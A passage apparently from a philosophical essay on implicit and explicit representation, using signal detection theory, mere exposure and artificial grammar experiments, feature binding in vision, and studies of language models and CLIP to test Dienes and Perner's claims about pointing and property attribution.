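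Perner and Dienes also gave a more practical reason for putting properties first. Westerberg and Marsolek had cited evidence that the brain encodes visual properties separately and binds them together later. Perner and Dienes thought this helped their case, because property information might sometimes reach higher brain regions without the binding information and still affect behaviour. They found it hard to imagine what effect a marker for the individual could have if it survived without the property information. But a marker that meant only "that one" could still guide the eyes or a hand. A person who sees something fly towards her from the side may raise an arm to block it before she has any idea what it is. Her response does depend on where the thing is, so whether the example counts against Perner and Dienes again depends on whether a place counts as a property.

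Giving up the general rule would weaken Dienes and Perner's framework less than it might seem. They describe it as a set of semi-independent modules: an account of representation, a definition of implicit and explicit, the hierarchy, and a theory of consciousness. A reader can, they say, reject one and keep the others to a degree. The argument about pointing depends only on the first two.

### What each view predicts

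The clearest test of Westerberg and Marsolek's view is to show a player a rapid series of animals and have her name each one, then say whether her answer belonged to the current animal or the one before it. On their view, a player who names the animals correctly must have a state that distinguishes them, so she should be able to answer the second question too. Dienes and Perner allow for a player who names almost every animal correctly but can only guess at the second question. If she says whatever comes to mind first, they would also expect her wrong answers to often be the name of the previous animal, and expect her to be as confident in them as in her right ones. The experimenter would have to ask the second question immediately, because a player who did distinguish the animals might soon forget which was which.

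An experimenter can test Barber's view by playing the spotlight game and then separating the light from the player's attention, for example by having someone outside the light wave or cough. If the player has no state for being highlighted, she should name the person who coughed as readily as the person in the light, and when all the lights are off she should name whoever she is looking at instead of saying that nobody is lit. Dienes and Perner's original rule and Westerberg and Marsolek's view both imply that a player who really attributes being highlighted to Anna would notice the difference. Barber's view and Perner and Dienes's reply both allow for a player who wouldn't.

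In the shelter game, a player with no state for being a cat will say "Rex" as easily as she said "Felix" if the experimenter brings out a dog she knows. Barber's view and the reply are both compatible with some players doing this, but they differ on how to describe what those players knew about Felix before the dog appeared. On Barber's view, the players could have represented Felix explicitly while representing implicitly that he was a cat. Perner and Dienes can agree only if they stop restricting the exception to properties like being highlighted. If they keep the restriction, they have to say that the players' answers never represented Felix as a cat, even though a listener could learn from those answers that he was one.

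## Whether a correct choice can be made without representing the property

Westerberg and Marsolek accepted that a player who points to the cat needs a state for the property of being a cat, and Barber's examples don't refute that claim. But the claim depends on the premise that, before pointing, she goes into one state for an animal that is a cat and a different state for one that isn't. She could instead choose correctly by comparing the two animals without classifying either of them, or by using something that usually goes along with being a cat, such as being small.

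### Picking the item with more evidence

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. The entry on it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 considered how people judge weights. Suppose someone holds 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other. The 20-gram weight feels heavier on average, but noise in the nervous system makes the feeling vary, so the lighter weight occasionally feels heavier. On this view, a person who then gives the wrong answer is reporting which weight felt heavier rather than guessing.

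We can treat the cat and the dog in the same way. Suppose each animal produces some amount of evidence for "cat" in the player. Measured in standard deviations, the evidence from dogs has a mean of 0, and the evidence from cats has a mean of d′, the player's sensitivity. If she sees one animal and has to say whether it is a cat, she needs a criterion, an amount of evidence above which she will say yes. In the forced choice, according to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), she presumably compares the two amounts of evidence and picks the larger, which requires no criterion.

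She is right whenever the cat produces more evidence than the dog. The difference between the two amounts has a mean of d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. If d′ is 1, the player picks the cat about 76 per cent of the time. In a yes-or-no test, the best she can do is to put her criterion halfway between the two means, which makes her right about 69 per cent of the time. If d′ is 2, the figures are 92 and 84 per cent.

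The formula assumes that the player doesn't favour one side and that the two amounts of evidence vary independently. If dim light reduces the evidence from both animals, comparing them cancels some of the noise. A correlation of 0.5 between the two amounts would raise the 76 per cent to 84. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that experiments on detecting a signal confirm the predicted advantage of forced choice, but that the prediction sometimes fails when people must distinguish two kinds of stimulus, as they do with cats and dogs.

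The gap between the two tests can be much wider if the player is cautious. Suppose d′ is 1 and she says "cat" only if the evidence exceeds 3. She will say it for about 2.3 per cent of cats and 0.1 per cent of dogs. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* gives her proportion correct as 0.5 + (H − F)/2 when the test contains equal numbers of each, where H is the proportion of cats she calls "cat" and F the proportion of dogs she calls "cat". She would therefore be right 51 per cent of the time, although she would find the cat in 76 per cent of forced choices. The same caution can make people with blindsight seem to see less than they do.

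The Encyclopedia recommends forced choice to researchers who only want to measure performance, because then they don't have to worry about the criterion. This is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know what the player represents, because the player can do well without ever deciding whether either animal is a cat.

### Scores without a verdict

Suppose a device gives each animal a score between 0 and 1 for how catlike it looks, and sounds an alarm if the score is above 0.5. In poor light, a cat scores 0.3 and a dog scores 0.1. The alarm stays silent for both, so if the device had to pick out the cat using the alarm alone, it would have to guess, but it can pick correctly by comparing the scores.

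This is a counterexample to the premise as Dienes and Perner worded it. They said the player must be able to go into a cat or no-cat state for each individual, but the alarm is in the same state for both animals. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix this trial but not the next one, where the light is better and the cat scores 0.8 to the dog's 0.4. No single threshold separates the cats from the dogs across both trials, although the cat has the higher score in each.

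Dienes and Perner could retreat to the weaker premise that the player has a state for each animal that varies with how catlike it is. The scores 0.3 and 0.1 are different states, and the device uses them to find cats, so it is reasonable to say they have the function of indicating something about cats. But a score for how catlike an animal is doesn't classify it as a cat. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer explicitly represents the temperature, but nothing in the thermometer represents the property of being hot unless someone has marked a line on the glass.

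The device does not need to determine whether either animal is a cat, because the experimenter has guaranteed that one of them is. It only has to choose the more catlike of the two. If the experimenter breaks the guarantee and shows it two dogs, it will point to the more catlike dog.

### Registering only the difference

A pan balance identifies the heavier object using even less information. In an idealised balance, the tilt depends only on the difference between the two weights, so 20 grams against 18 gives the same tilt as 120 against 118. The pull of each pan on the beam might still count as a state for the object in that pan. A rubber sheet stretched between two chambers of gas avoids this objection. It bulges towards the chamber with the lower pressure, and its shape depends only on the difference between the two pressures.

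A device could find cats in a similar way if a weighted sum of features is enough to tell how catlike an animal is. Suppose it measures n features of the animal on the left, x₁ to xₙ, and the same features of the animal on the right, y₁ to yₙ. It could compute a score for each animal and subtract one from the other:

(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) − (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ)

Or it could subtract the features first and apply the weights afterwards:

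w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

The two results are always equal, so devices built either way make the same choice for every pair of animals. A device that uses the first formula computes a cat score for each animal, while one that uses the second computes only a set of differences between the animals (in ear shape or muzzle length, for example) and a total that is positive when the animal on the left is more catlike.

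The second method fails if features matter in combination. If pointed ears suggest a cat only when the muzzle is short, the device has to match each animal's ears to its muzzle before it subtracts anything. The method would also fail on raw images because, as DiCarlo and Cox explained, no weighted sum of the retina's outputs separates one object from another across changes of angle and light. A system that finds cats in ordinary pictures therefore has to do a lot of processing on each animal separately, but it can skip the last step of turning that animal's features into a score or a verdict.

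Whether the premise is true thus depends on which version of it we have in mind and how the player makes her choice.

| Before pointing, the player has … | Alarm for each animal | Compared scores | Difference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| one state for a cat and another for a non-cat | true | false | false |
| a state for each animal that varies with how catlike it is | true | true | false |
| a state that varies with which animal is more catlike | true | true | true |

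Only the version in the last row is true of all three, and it doesn't support Dienes and Perner's conclusion. A player who satisfies it represents one animal as more catlike than the other, but may represent nothing about either animal alone. Dienes and Perner could reply that this relation is an explicit property of the pair, but it isn't the property of being a cat, which they said the player must represent.

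Signal detection theory assumes that people have a separate amount of evidence for each item. High accuracy doesn't confirm this, because the formula for accuracy depends only on how the difference in evidence between the two items is distributed. An experimenter can learn more by showing the animals one after the other. A player who registers only differences between animals in view can't do this task, because the first animal is gone when the second appears. A player who succeeds must have remembered something about the first animal, though possibly its features rather than a score.

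### Liking a shape without recognising it

In the pointing game, showing a large cat and a small dog would reveal whether a player was really looking for small animals. Psychologists have found cues that are much harder to notice than size, including some that their own experiments produced.

One of them comes from the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them. In *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) tested whether the effect occurs even when people can't recognise what they encountered. They made 20 irregular black octagons and divided them into two sets of ten. Each of their 24 participants saw one set, with every octagon flashed five times. Each flash lasted a thousandth of a second and was filtered to be so dim that people in preliminary tests had recognised the shapes no better than chance.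 The participants then saw ten pairs, each with an old octagon and a new one, for one second per pair. They said which octagon they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. Half of them made all their liking choices first, and the other half started with recognition.

Participants picked the old octagon 48 per cent of the time when asked which one they had seen, and 60 per cent of the time when asked which one they liked. Seventeen participants distinguished old from new better by liking than by recognition, and four did the reverse. Confidence made a difference only to liking. Participants liked the old octagon 48 per cent of the time when they said they were guessing, 63 per cent when they were half-sure of their preference, and 60 per cent when they were sure. Their recognition stayed near chance even when they were sure of it.

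A researcher who saw only the liking choices would find that these people could tell old octagons from new ones, and might conclude that they had a state for "seen before". The recognition answers suggest that they didn't. The flashes changed something in them that made the old octagons more appealing, but it doesn't follow that this change had the function of indicating that an octagon was old. This isn't quite the pointing game, because the experimenters asked people which octagon they liked, not which was old. If they had told people to find the old octagon by choosing the one they liked, it would have been the pointing game, and people who followed the instruction would presumably have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

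People may sometimes do this without being told to. *Lateralized Mere Exposure* (Price, 2002) describes earlier work by Price and Whittlesea in which people selected old items above chance when they used a "non-analytic" strategy, but not when they used an analytic one. Price and Whittlesea concluded that liking and recognition differed because the two questions encouraged different strategies.

The original 48 per cent comes from 240 choices and has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the participants might have had a slight ability to recognise the octagons. Seamon, Brody and Kauff later found the same difference between liking and recognition. However, in three experiments reported in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, Fox and Burns found no exposure effect for stimuli that people didn't recognise.

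In 1987, Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt reported that the effect extended beyond liking. Exposure made people more likely to pick the old shape when asked which of two was brighter, and also when asked which was darker. A change in how bright the shape looked couldn't explain both results. As Price explains their theory, exposure activates a representation of the shape, which makes it stand out from the new one, and people use this activation to answer whatever question they are asked.

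Price points out that the theory has trouble explaining why recognition stays at chance, since if the activation can influence any judgement, it should influence that one too. A rival theory, that people find old shapes easier to process and attribute the ease to whatever quality they are judging, has the same problem. A third theory is that ease of processing is itself pleasant, which explains judgements of liking more readily than judgements of darkness. *Cardiovascular change during encoding predicts the nonconscious mere exposure effect* (2014) argues that ease of processing probably doesn't explain its results with words, and that an emotional process contributes.

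Whichever theory is right, the brightness and darkness judgments show how the pointing argument can go wrong. Suppose the old shapes in such an experiment had been slightly brighter than the new ones, by too little for anyone to see. Participants would have picked the brighter shape more often than chance, and the argument would have wrongly credited them with a state that represents brightness. The experimenter could have discovered the mistake by asking for the darker shape, because participants would have kept picking the old shapes.

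### Letter strings and their fragments

In mere exposure, the cue has little to do with the property the experimenter asks about, but the two are harder to tell apart in artificial grammar learning, which the psychologist Arthur Reber began to study in the 1960s. People memorise strings of letters without knowing that a set of rules, a finite-state grammar, produced them. The grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and every route from the start to an exit spells a grammatical string. The experimenter then tells people that there were rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. They typically get about 65 per cent right, although they can't say what the rules are. Reber claimed that much of what they know is probably unavailable to consciousness.

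People who correctly judge whether strings of letters follow an artificial grammar might not know its rules, even unconsciously. In several experiments with one such grammar, people study strings such as MTTVT and VXVRX, and later have to reject VXX. None of the strings they studied contains the pair XX, so they can reject VXX because the pair looks unfamiliar. Perruchet and Pacteau showed in 1990 that people could rate isolated pairs of letters as permitted or not. These ratings were enough to explain how well people had sorted strings in which the position of a pair didn't matter, but people were also sensitive to position, which the ratings didn't explain.

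Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, tested a fuller version of the fragment account. One group of participants studied 20 grammatical strings, each shown six times for five seconds, and then classified 50 strings as grammatical or not, twice. They described any rules they had used. The experimenter then gave them beginnings of strings, zero to five letters long, and asked for each of the grammar's five letters whether it could come next. Dienes and colleagues calculated how well each person would have classified the strings using only these answers, and did the same for the rules the person had described.

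| Group | Actual sorting | Predicted from next-letter answers | Predicted from stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied grammatical strings only | 65% | 63% | 55% |
| Also studied ungrammatical strings, marked in red | 60% | 59% | 52% |

The next-letter answers predicted the average score well, but the stated rules didn't. In a second experiment, people who studied the strings without distraction sorted 69 per cent correctly, compared with 62 per cent for people who had to call out random digits as they studied. The distraction also lowered next-letter scores, from 66 to 57 per cent.

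So people can achieve these scores by knowing which letters tend to follow which, without needing a state for "grammatical". The evidence that they actually use this knowledge is weaker. In the first experiment, people's scores on the two tests were only weakly correlated, at 0.29. Two people with the same score may have reached it in different ways.

The fragment account also becomes harder to distinguish from Reber's as the fragments get longer. Knowing that XX is a bad pair gives someone a rough cue to grammaticality, but someone who knows, for every possible beginning, which letters may come next and whether the string may stop there knows everything in the diagram. No particular fragment length separates having a cue from knowing the grammar. If such a person uses one state to sum up how well a string fits what she knows, and sorts the strings by it, we could reasonably say that the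 state has the function of indicating whether a string is grammatical.

### Which of two sentences is more probable

Linguists have a similar problem with language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A model's predictions assign a probability to any string of words, because the probability of the whole is a product:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given all the words before it)

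Researchers often test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". They count the model as correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews behavioural tests of syntax alongside studies that probe or alter a model's internal states. Millière finds growing evidence that language models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences, even from no more text than a child might plausibly encounter. Critics object that the models learn only how people use language and not the competence behind it, but Millière thinks it may be too early to dismiss the models on those grounds.

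A minimal pair is a forced choice, and the model can pass it without its probabilities separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| The keys are on the table | 10⁻⁹ |
| The keys is on the table | 10⁻¹² |
| The abbots are in the helicopter | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The abbots is in the helicopter | 10⁻¹⁹ |

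In both pairs, the grammatical sentence is a thousand times more probable than the ungrammatical one. But any probability threshold low enough to admit the grammatical sentence about abbots also admits "The keys is on the table". The catlike scores had the same problem, since the right item always had the higher score but no threshold would have separated the right items from the wrong ones.

The reason is that people seldom mention abbots in helicopters. The probability of a sentence is roughly the probability that someone wants to convey a certain message, multiplied by the probability that they will put it in those words. The two sentences in a minimal pair convey nearly the same message, so the first factor largely cancels when we compare them, and the remaining difference is mostly due to form. A difference within a pair can therefore be evidence about grammar, even though the probability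 of a single sentence is weak evidence. A model can also have learned grammar and still give some ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than some grammatical ones.

Researchers normally obtain the two sentences' probabilities separately and compare them themselves. The model must therefore have a value for each sentence, rather than registering only the difference between them as a balance might. But training gave those values the function of predicting words, so by Dienes and Perner's definition they explicitly represent how likely a word is to come next. The probabilities alone don't show whether the model also has a state with the function of indicating that a sentence is grammatical, or that its subject is plural.

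A model that had learned only which words tend to be neighbours would correctly choose "keys are" over "keys is". In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the same model would wrongly choose "is", because the singular noun "cabinet" is next to the verb. A model that gets both kinds of sentence right must use more than neighbouring words.

### Answer options, validity and plausibility

Benchmarks for language models often consist of multiple-choice questions, and the options themselves can contain cues to the answer. For example, a test writer may add qualifications to the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it, which makes it the longest option. A model that has learned to pick the longest option would then do better than chance without using the question. Researchers can check for this by giving the model only the options. If each question has four options and the model gets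 40 per cent right, when chance is 25 per cent, the options contain cues to the answers.

The content of an option can also be a cue. In 2024, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi gave language models sets of premises with several possible conclusions. The models tended to choose plausible conclusions as valid, whether or not they followed from the premises. A model can classify "some dogs are canines" as true without using any premises.

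Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, investigated this bias inside the models. They had ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families label 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) as valid or invalid. A valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, as in "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats". The results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, were as follows.

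| Argument | Correct when answering at once | Correct after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |

In the first two rows, plausibility and validity favor the same answer. A researcher who had tested only those arguments would have seen almost perfect performance and might have concluded that the model represents validity. The last two rows show that plausibility influenced the model's choices. But it can't have been the only influence, since a model that used plausibility alone would have got every argument in those rows wrong. The model seems to have used information about both plausibility and validity.

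Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias by averaging two differences. For valid arguments, they subtracted the model's accuracy when the conclusion was false from its accuracy when the conclusion was true, and they did the reverse for invalid arguments. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it decides every answer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it reasoned first.

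To see where the bias came from, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it gave its answer. They subtracted the average state before "invalid" answers from the average state before "valid" answers, which gave a direction in the space of possible states. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using a task in which the model judged single statements true or false. The two directions were quite similar. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64. The similarity between validity and two other distinctions, harmless or harmful and broader or narrower term, stayed between −0.17 and 0.17.

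Next, they added the validity direction to the model's state or subtracted it, which could reverse almost all of the model's validity judgements. The plausibility direction did the same for judgements of truth, and each direction also reversed many judgements of the other kind. Finally, they took the difference between the model's average states in the validity and truth tasks, and added 1.5 times that difference to its state while it was judging validity. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

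These interventions are good evidence that the two judgements depend on overlapping states, but it is less clear that the states are about validity and plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the states by the model's answers, not by whether the arguments were valid, and the directions had a strong effect only in the later layers, close to the output. A state that meant "give the approving answer" would fit these facts fairly well, since "valid" and "true" are both terms of approval. The low similarity to the other two distinctions is evidence against a general approval state, but not against one that covers only these two words.

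The overlap doesn't fully explain the bias either. Across models and prompts, more similar directions tended to go with more bias. But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias without making the directions significantly less similar. Something else must change when a model reasons before it answers, and Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open what that is.

### What controls can rule out

A matched pair is useful because its two sentences are alike in almost everything, such as length and topic, except the property in question. But changing that property also changes other things. "Is" is a more common word than "are", so a model that always preferred "is" would choose correctly every time if every subject in the test were singular. Researchers can correct for this by including as many plural subjects as singular ones, but only if they notice the problem.

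Testing a model on the options alone does not establish how it chooses when it also sees the question. Even if it does no better than chance, the question may supply a cue when it is added, such as words it shares with the correct answer. A model that does better than chance may still rely on the question when it has one. A capable model might also guess the question from the options and answer it from what it knows.

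Reversing a cue is a more direct test, as the large cat and the small dog do for size and valid arguments with false conclusions do for plausibility. If the player points to the dog, she was using size. If she points to the cat, she wasn't using size alone, but she may have been using another cue that the experimenter hasn't thought of. Results between the extremes are harder to interpret. The 61 per cent for valid arguments with false conclusions could mean that validity and plausibility both affect every answer the model gives, or that validity determines some answers and plausibility the rest.

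Testing for transfer to new materials can rule out cues that nobody has identified. If a player has learned to find cats in photographs and can also find them in line drawings, she wasn't relying on the texture of fur. She might still be relying on the shape of the ears, which drawings preserve. If she fails with the drawings, she may still have had a cat state for photographs, just as someone who can't recognise a friend in fog may do so easily in daylight.

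For any set of test items, some cue other than the property would give the right answer every time. But the more the items vary, the more closely such a cue has to follow the property. An ear shape that picked out cats in photographs, drawings and silhouettes, from every angle and with foxes among the alternatives, would have to be so specific that few other animals had it. As with long letter fragments, it then becomes less clear that the player is using a substitute for the property rather than detecting the property itself.

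None of these controls rules out comparison, because a player who picks the more catlike animal can pass them all without deciding whether either one is a cat. To find out whether she can decide, the experimenter has to show her one animal at a time, or include pairs of dogs and let her answer "neither". Even then, the new question may lead her to adopt a criterion she didn't have before. Her success would show that she can classify a single animal, but not that she did so when choosing between two.

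## Whether a system can hold a property without attaching it to an individual

According to Westerberg and Marsolek, a system never has a state for a property without also having states for the individual and for the link between them. Dienes and Perner think a system can have a state for the property alone. Each side cited how the brain encodes colour, motion and shape as support for its view.

### What feature maps contain

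Different areas of the brain specialise in different visual features. *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* describes patients whose brain damage selectively impaired their perception of colour, motion or some aspects of form. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* explains that cells in the early stages of vision form maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells receive signals from neighbouring points on the retina. When someone looks at a red ball to the left of a green cup, one map registers red on the left and another registers a round outline on the left.

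Since the maps are separate, the brain still has to work out that the red thing is the round one. This helps Westerberg and Marsolek's case, because a brain that routinely binds properties to objects doesn't leave the individual implicit. They could add that any map that registers red registers it at a place, and the place partly singles out the ball.

Perner and Dienes answer that the maps don't represent places explicitly. The brain has a state for red-on-the-left and another for round-on-the-left, but no single state for "left" that both share. They conclude that this stage doesn't represent the individual explicitly, although a later stage can still bind the features to that individual.

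But the same reasoning applies to the property. The colour map has a state for red-on-the-left and another for red-on-the-right, but no single state for red. A later cell could respond to red anywhere by adding up activity across the colour map, just as another could respond to anything on the left by adding up activity across the different maps. So the maps show that a state can combine a property with a place before the brain has a separate state for either. They don't show that the property becomes explicit before the individual.

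A result from the psychologist Bruce Bridgeman is ambiguous in a similar way. He found that the visual system we use to recognise things can select which object the system that guides movement acts on. Perner and Dienes allow that this may have involved explicitly representing an individual, but point out that the recognition system might only have specified a region of space.

### Features in the wrong combinations

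In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory, in which the visual system registers features separately and binds them by focusing attention on one place at a time. If attention is spread over several objects, the system may combine the features of one with those of another. In 1982 Treisman and Hilary Schmidt looked for such errors by briefly showing people a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end. They asked for the digits first so that people couldn't concentrate on any one letter.

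People often reported letters in the wrong color. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* gives an example in which people see blue As and red Bs and may then report a blue B or a red A. These errors, called illusory conjunctions, are more common than reports that include a feature absent from the display, such as a green A.

In one search experiment, people looked for a coloured letter, such as a red N, among three letters. When it was present, they found it 68 per cent of the time. When the display contained a red letter and an N in another colour, they wrongly reported a red N 35 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 22 per cent for displays such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S, where they would have had to misperceive a feature to report a red N. Having both features in the display, on different letters, therefore added 13 percentage points to the rate of false reports.

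It is less clear why this happens. Treisman and Schmidt found that conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors only when people's attention was occupied. But *Illusory conjunctions*, a later study, points out that the conditions they compared also differed in how long the display lasted, how soon people reported what they saw, and how sure they could be of where to look. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) argues from new experiments that the standard explanation needs revision.

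A person who reports a blue B may have registered that there was something blue and that there was a B, without attaching the colour to any letter, and then combined the two when asked. In that case she represented properties without individuals, as the hierarchy allows. Or she may have attached the blue to the wrong letter, which is compatible with Westerberg and Marsolek's view because a false attribution has the same parts as a true one.

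Sometimes people clearly attach a feature to the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues designed a display in which red dots drift up and green dots drift down in the centre of the screen, while near the edge red dots drift down and green dots drift up. People who look at the centre see the red dots near the edge drifting up too. They can look for as long as they like, so faulty memory of the display doesn't explain the error.

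A wrong attribution doesn't require an earlier stage at which the feature was unattached, because the feature could have been attached to a place imprecisely. If the visual system registers only roughly where blue is, the blue may end up on a neighbouring letter but seldom on one across the screen. According to *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, people usually combine features only if they are close together, as we would expect if features come with a rough location. The paper also says that damage to parts of the parietal lobe, which help to direct attention, can lead people to combine features that are far apart.

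Severe damage to both parietal lobes can cause Bálint's syndrome, in which a person sees only one object at a time. Treisman and her colleagues studied a patient known as RM, who wrongly combined the colours and shapes of two letters even when he could look at them for ten seconds. *A world unglued* describes another test, in which RM did poorly when he had to read a word written in colour and ignore one written in white. He also had great difficulty saying where things were on a screen. *Seeing without a Scene* reports a patient who could read a word but not name the colour of its ink. Another patient, shown an opaque yellow water pitcher, said it looked like a "pitcher of lemonade". She got the shape and colour right but attributed the colour to a liquid that wasn't there.

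These patients seem to represent properties without attaching them to the right individuals, but their failure to say which object has a property is weak evidence that nothing in them links the two. Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher, who gave RM the test with coloured and white words, also tested him indirectly by asking him only to name the colour. A word naming a different colour slowed him down more when it was the coloured word than when it was the white one. Something in him must have registered which word had the colour, even though he couldn't report it.

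Illusory conjunctions don't bear on Barber's view, since he never denied that a property can be explicit while the individual is implicit.

### Following objects without their features

Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested in 1988 whether people can keep track of objects that look the same. They showed people ten identical crosses and marked up to five of them as targets by flashing them. All ten then moved around unpredictably for several seconds. At the end, people had to say whether a new flash had fallen on a target, and with five targets they were right nearly 90 per cent of the time. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that someone who moved her attention from one target to the next, updating a list of their positions, would have been right about 40 per cent of the time.

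Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that the visual system has a few indexes, which work like fingers placed on the objects. A finger on a moving object stays on it whatever the object looks like, and doesn't describe it. In later experiments, people could often say where a target had been and which way it was going when it vanished, but not what colour or shape it was. When Pylyshyn gave each target a number at the start, people were much better at the end at picking out the targets than at saying which number each one had.

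People in these experiments have to tell targets from non-targets, and they do so by whether an object has an index. By Dienes and Perner's argument about pointing, they therefore have a state for the property of being a target. This makes the experiments an imperfect example of the case Barber described, in which the individual is explicit and the property is not. A better example would be someone who follows the objects because they flashed but is never asked which ones did.

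The experiments are a stronger challenge to Perner and Dienes's fallback claim that some explicit property must individuate the object. The crosses had the same colour and shape, so only their positions and movements could distinguish them. Pylyshyn denied that the visual system uses even these to keep track of an object. However, people lose track of targets more often when other objects pass close by, which suggests that they rely on an imprecise record of where each target is. Even if a position counts as a property, no single position identifies a moving cross for long, so the individuating property would have to be something like being on a certain path.

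In a similar example, Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants a blue rubber elephant and a red toy truck that came out from behind a screen one at a time. Until about 12 months of age, infants apparently didn't conclude that there must be two objects. Perner and Dienes suggest that the younger infants used continuous movement to individuate a single object but never attributed being red or being a truck to it. If they had, they could have noticed the contradiction when a blue elephant appeared. On this account, the infants represent the individual and the property but not the link between them, which is possible under the hierarchy but not under the all-or-none view. However, an infant who attached the features to the object but forgot them while it was behind the screen would behave the same way.

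### Matching pictures to captions

Researchers have to infer from people's behaviour whether a property was ever unattached to an individual, but in an artificial network they can also examine the internal states. Much of the work on networks concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match pictures with captions. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a separate text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. CLIP scores the match by the cosine similarity of the two lists.

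During training, CLIP had to give each picture's own caption a higher score than the other captions in the same batch. Captions that use the same words in a different arrangement seldom turn up together. To pick "a red cube and a blue sphere" over "two dogs on a beach", it is enough to register red, blue, cube and sphere. Suppose each encoder had one vector for each of these concepts and added them up. Because the order of addition makes no difference,

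(red + cube) + (blue + sphere) = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

and the two scenes would have exactly the same embedding. Researchers call such a model a bag of words.

By 2023, several groups had used paired captions to test whether CLIP had information about which properties belong to which object. They showed it a picture, such as one of an orange square and a blue triangle, and compared its score for the right caption with its score for one that swapped the colours. In this forced choice, both captions mention all the right properties, so a system can do better than chance only if it uses information about which properties go together. CLIP did little better than chance, and many researchers concluded that it lacked that information.

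Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's image embeddings contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour or other attribute from the embedding of a scene with two objects, and tested the probes on new combinations. They then left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to multiply the text embeddings before comparing them with the image embeddings, using captions with the attributes swapped as wrong answers.

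| Set of pictures | CLIP picks the right caption | Probe on image | Probe on text | Right caption after adding the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 56% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes not tied to position) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Chance is 50 per cent for the captions. For the probes, Koishigarina and colleagues put it at 12 per cent for two of the sets and 25 per cent for the other, but 50 per cent is a better, stricter baseline, because someone who knew which two colours and which two shapes were in a scene, but not how they were paired, could get a shape's colour right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to identify only which attributes were present. Probes still reached 66 per cent on the images and 85 per cent on the text, so even these encoders retained some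 information about the combinations. CLIP's scores are clearly higher, but the gap for text is modest.

Another test used a task from research on human attention. A picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and the question is whether it also contains a red sphere, which would add no new colour or shape. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching stayed at chance.

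So both encoders preserve information about which colour goes with which shape, but in different forms, and the matching score can't use it. Multiplying the text embeddings by a matrix can't add information, so the improvement in the last column must come from information already in both embeddings.

By Dienes and Perner's definition, CLIP does not represent the link explicitly, at least when it matches captions. Information about the link makes almost no difference to its choices, and it is hard to see what would give that information the function of indicating the link. CLIP's matching is therefore a fairly good example of a system using properties without attaching them to individuals. Westerberg and Marsolek could reply that CLIP attributes redness to the whole picture. But CLIP receives one picture at a time and needs no state to represent which picture it is, so the individual is as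 implicit as in the naming game.

### One state for each combination

In the follow-up study *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) examined what the probes were detecting. They found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object, such as "red cube" and "blue sphere". When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the probes' outputs matched the edited scene.

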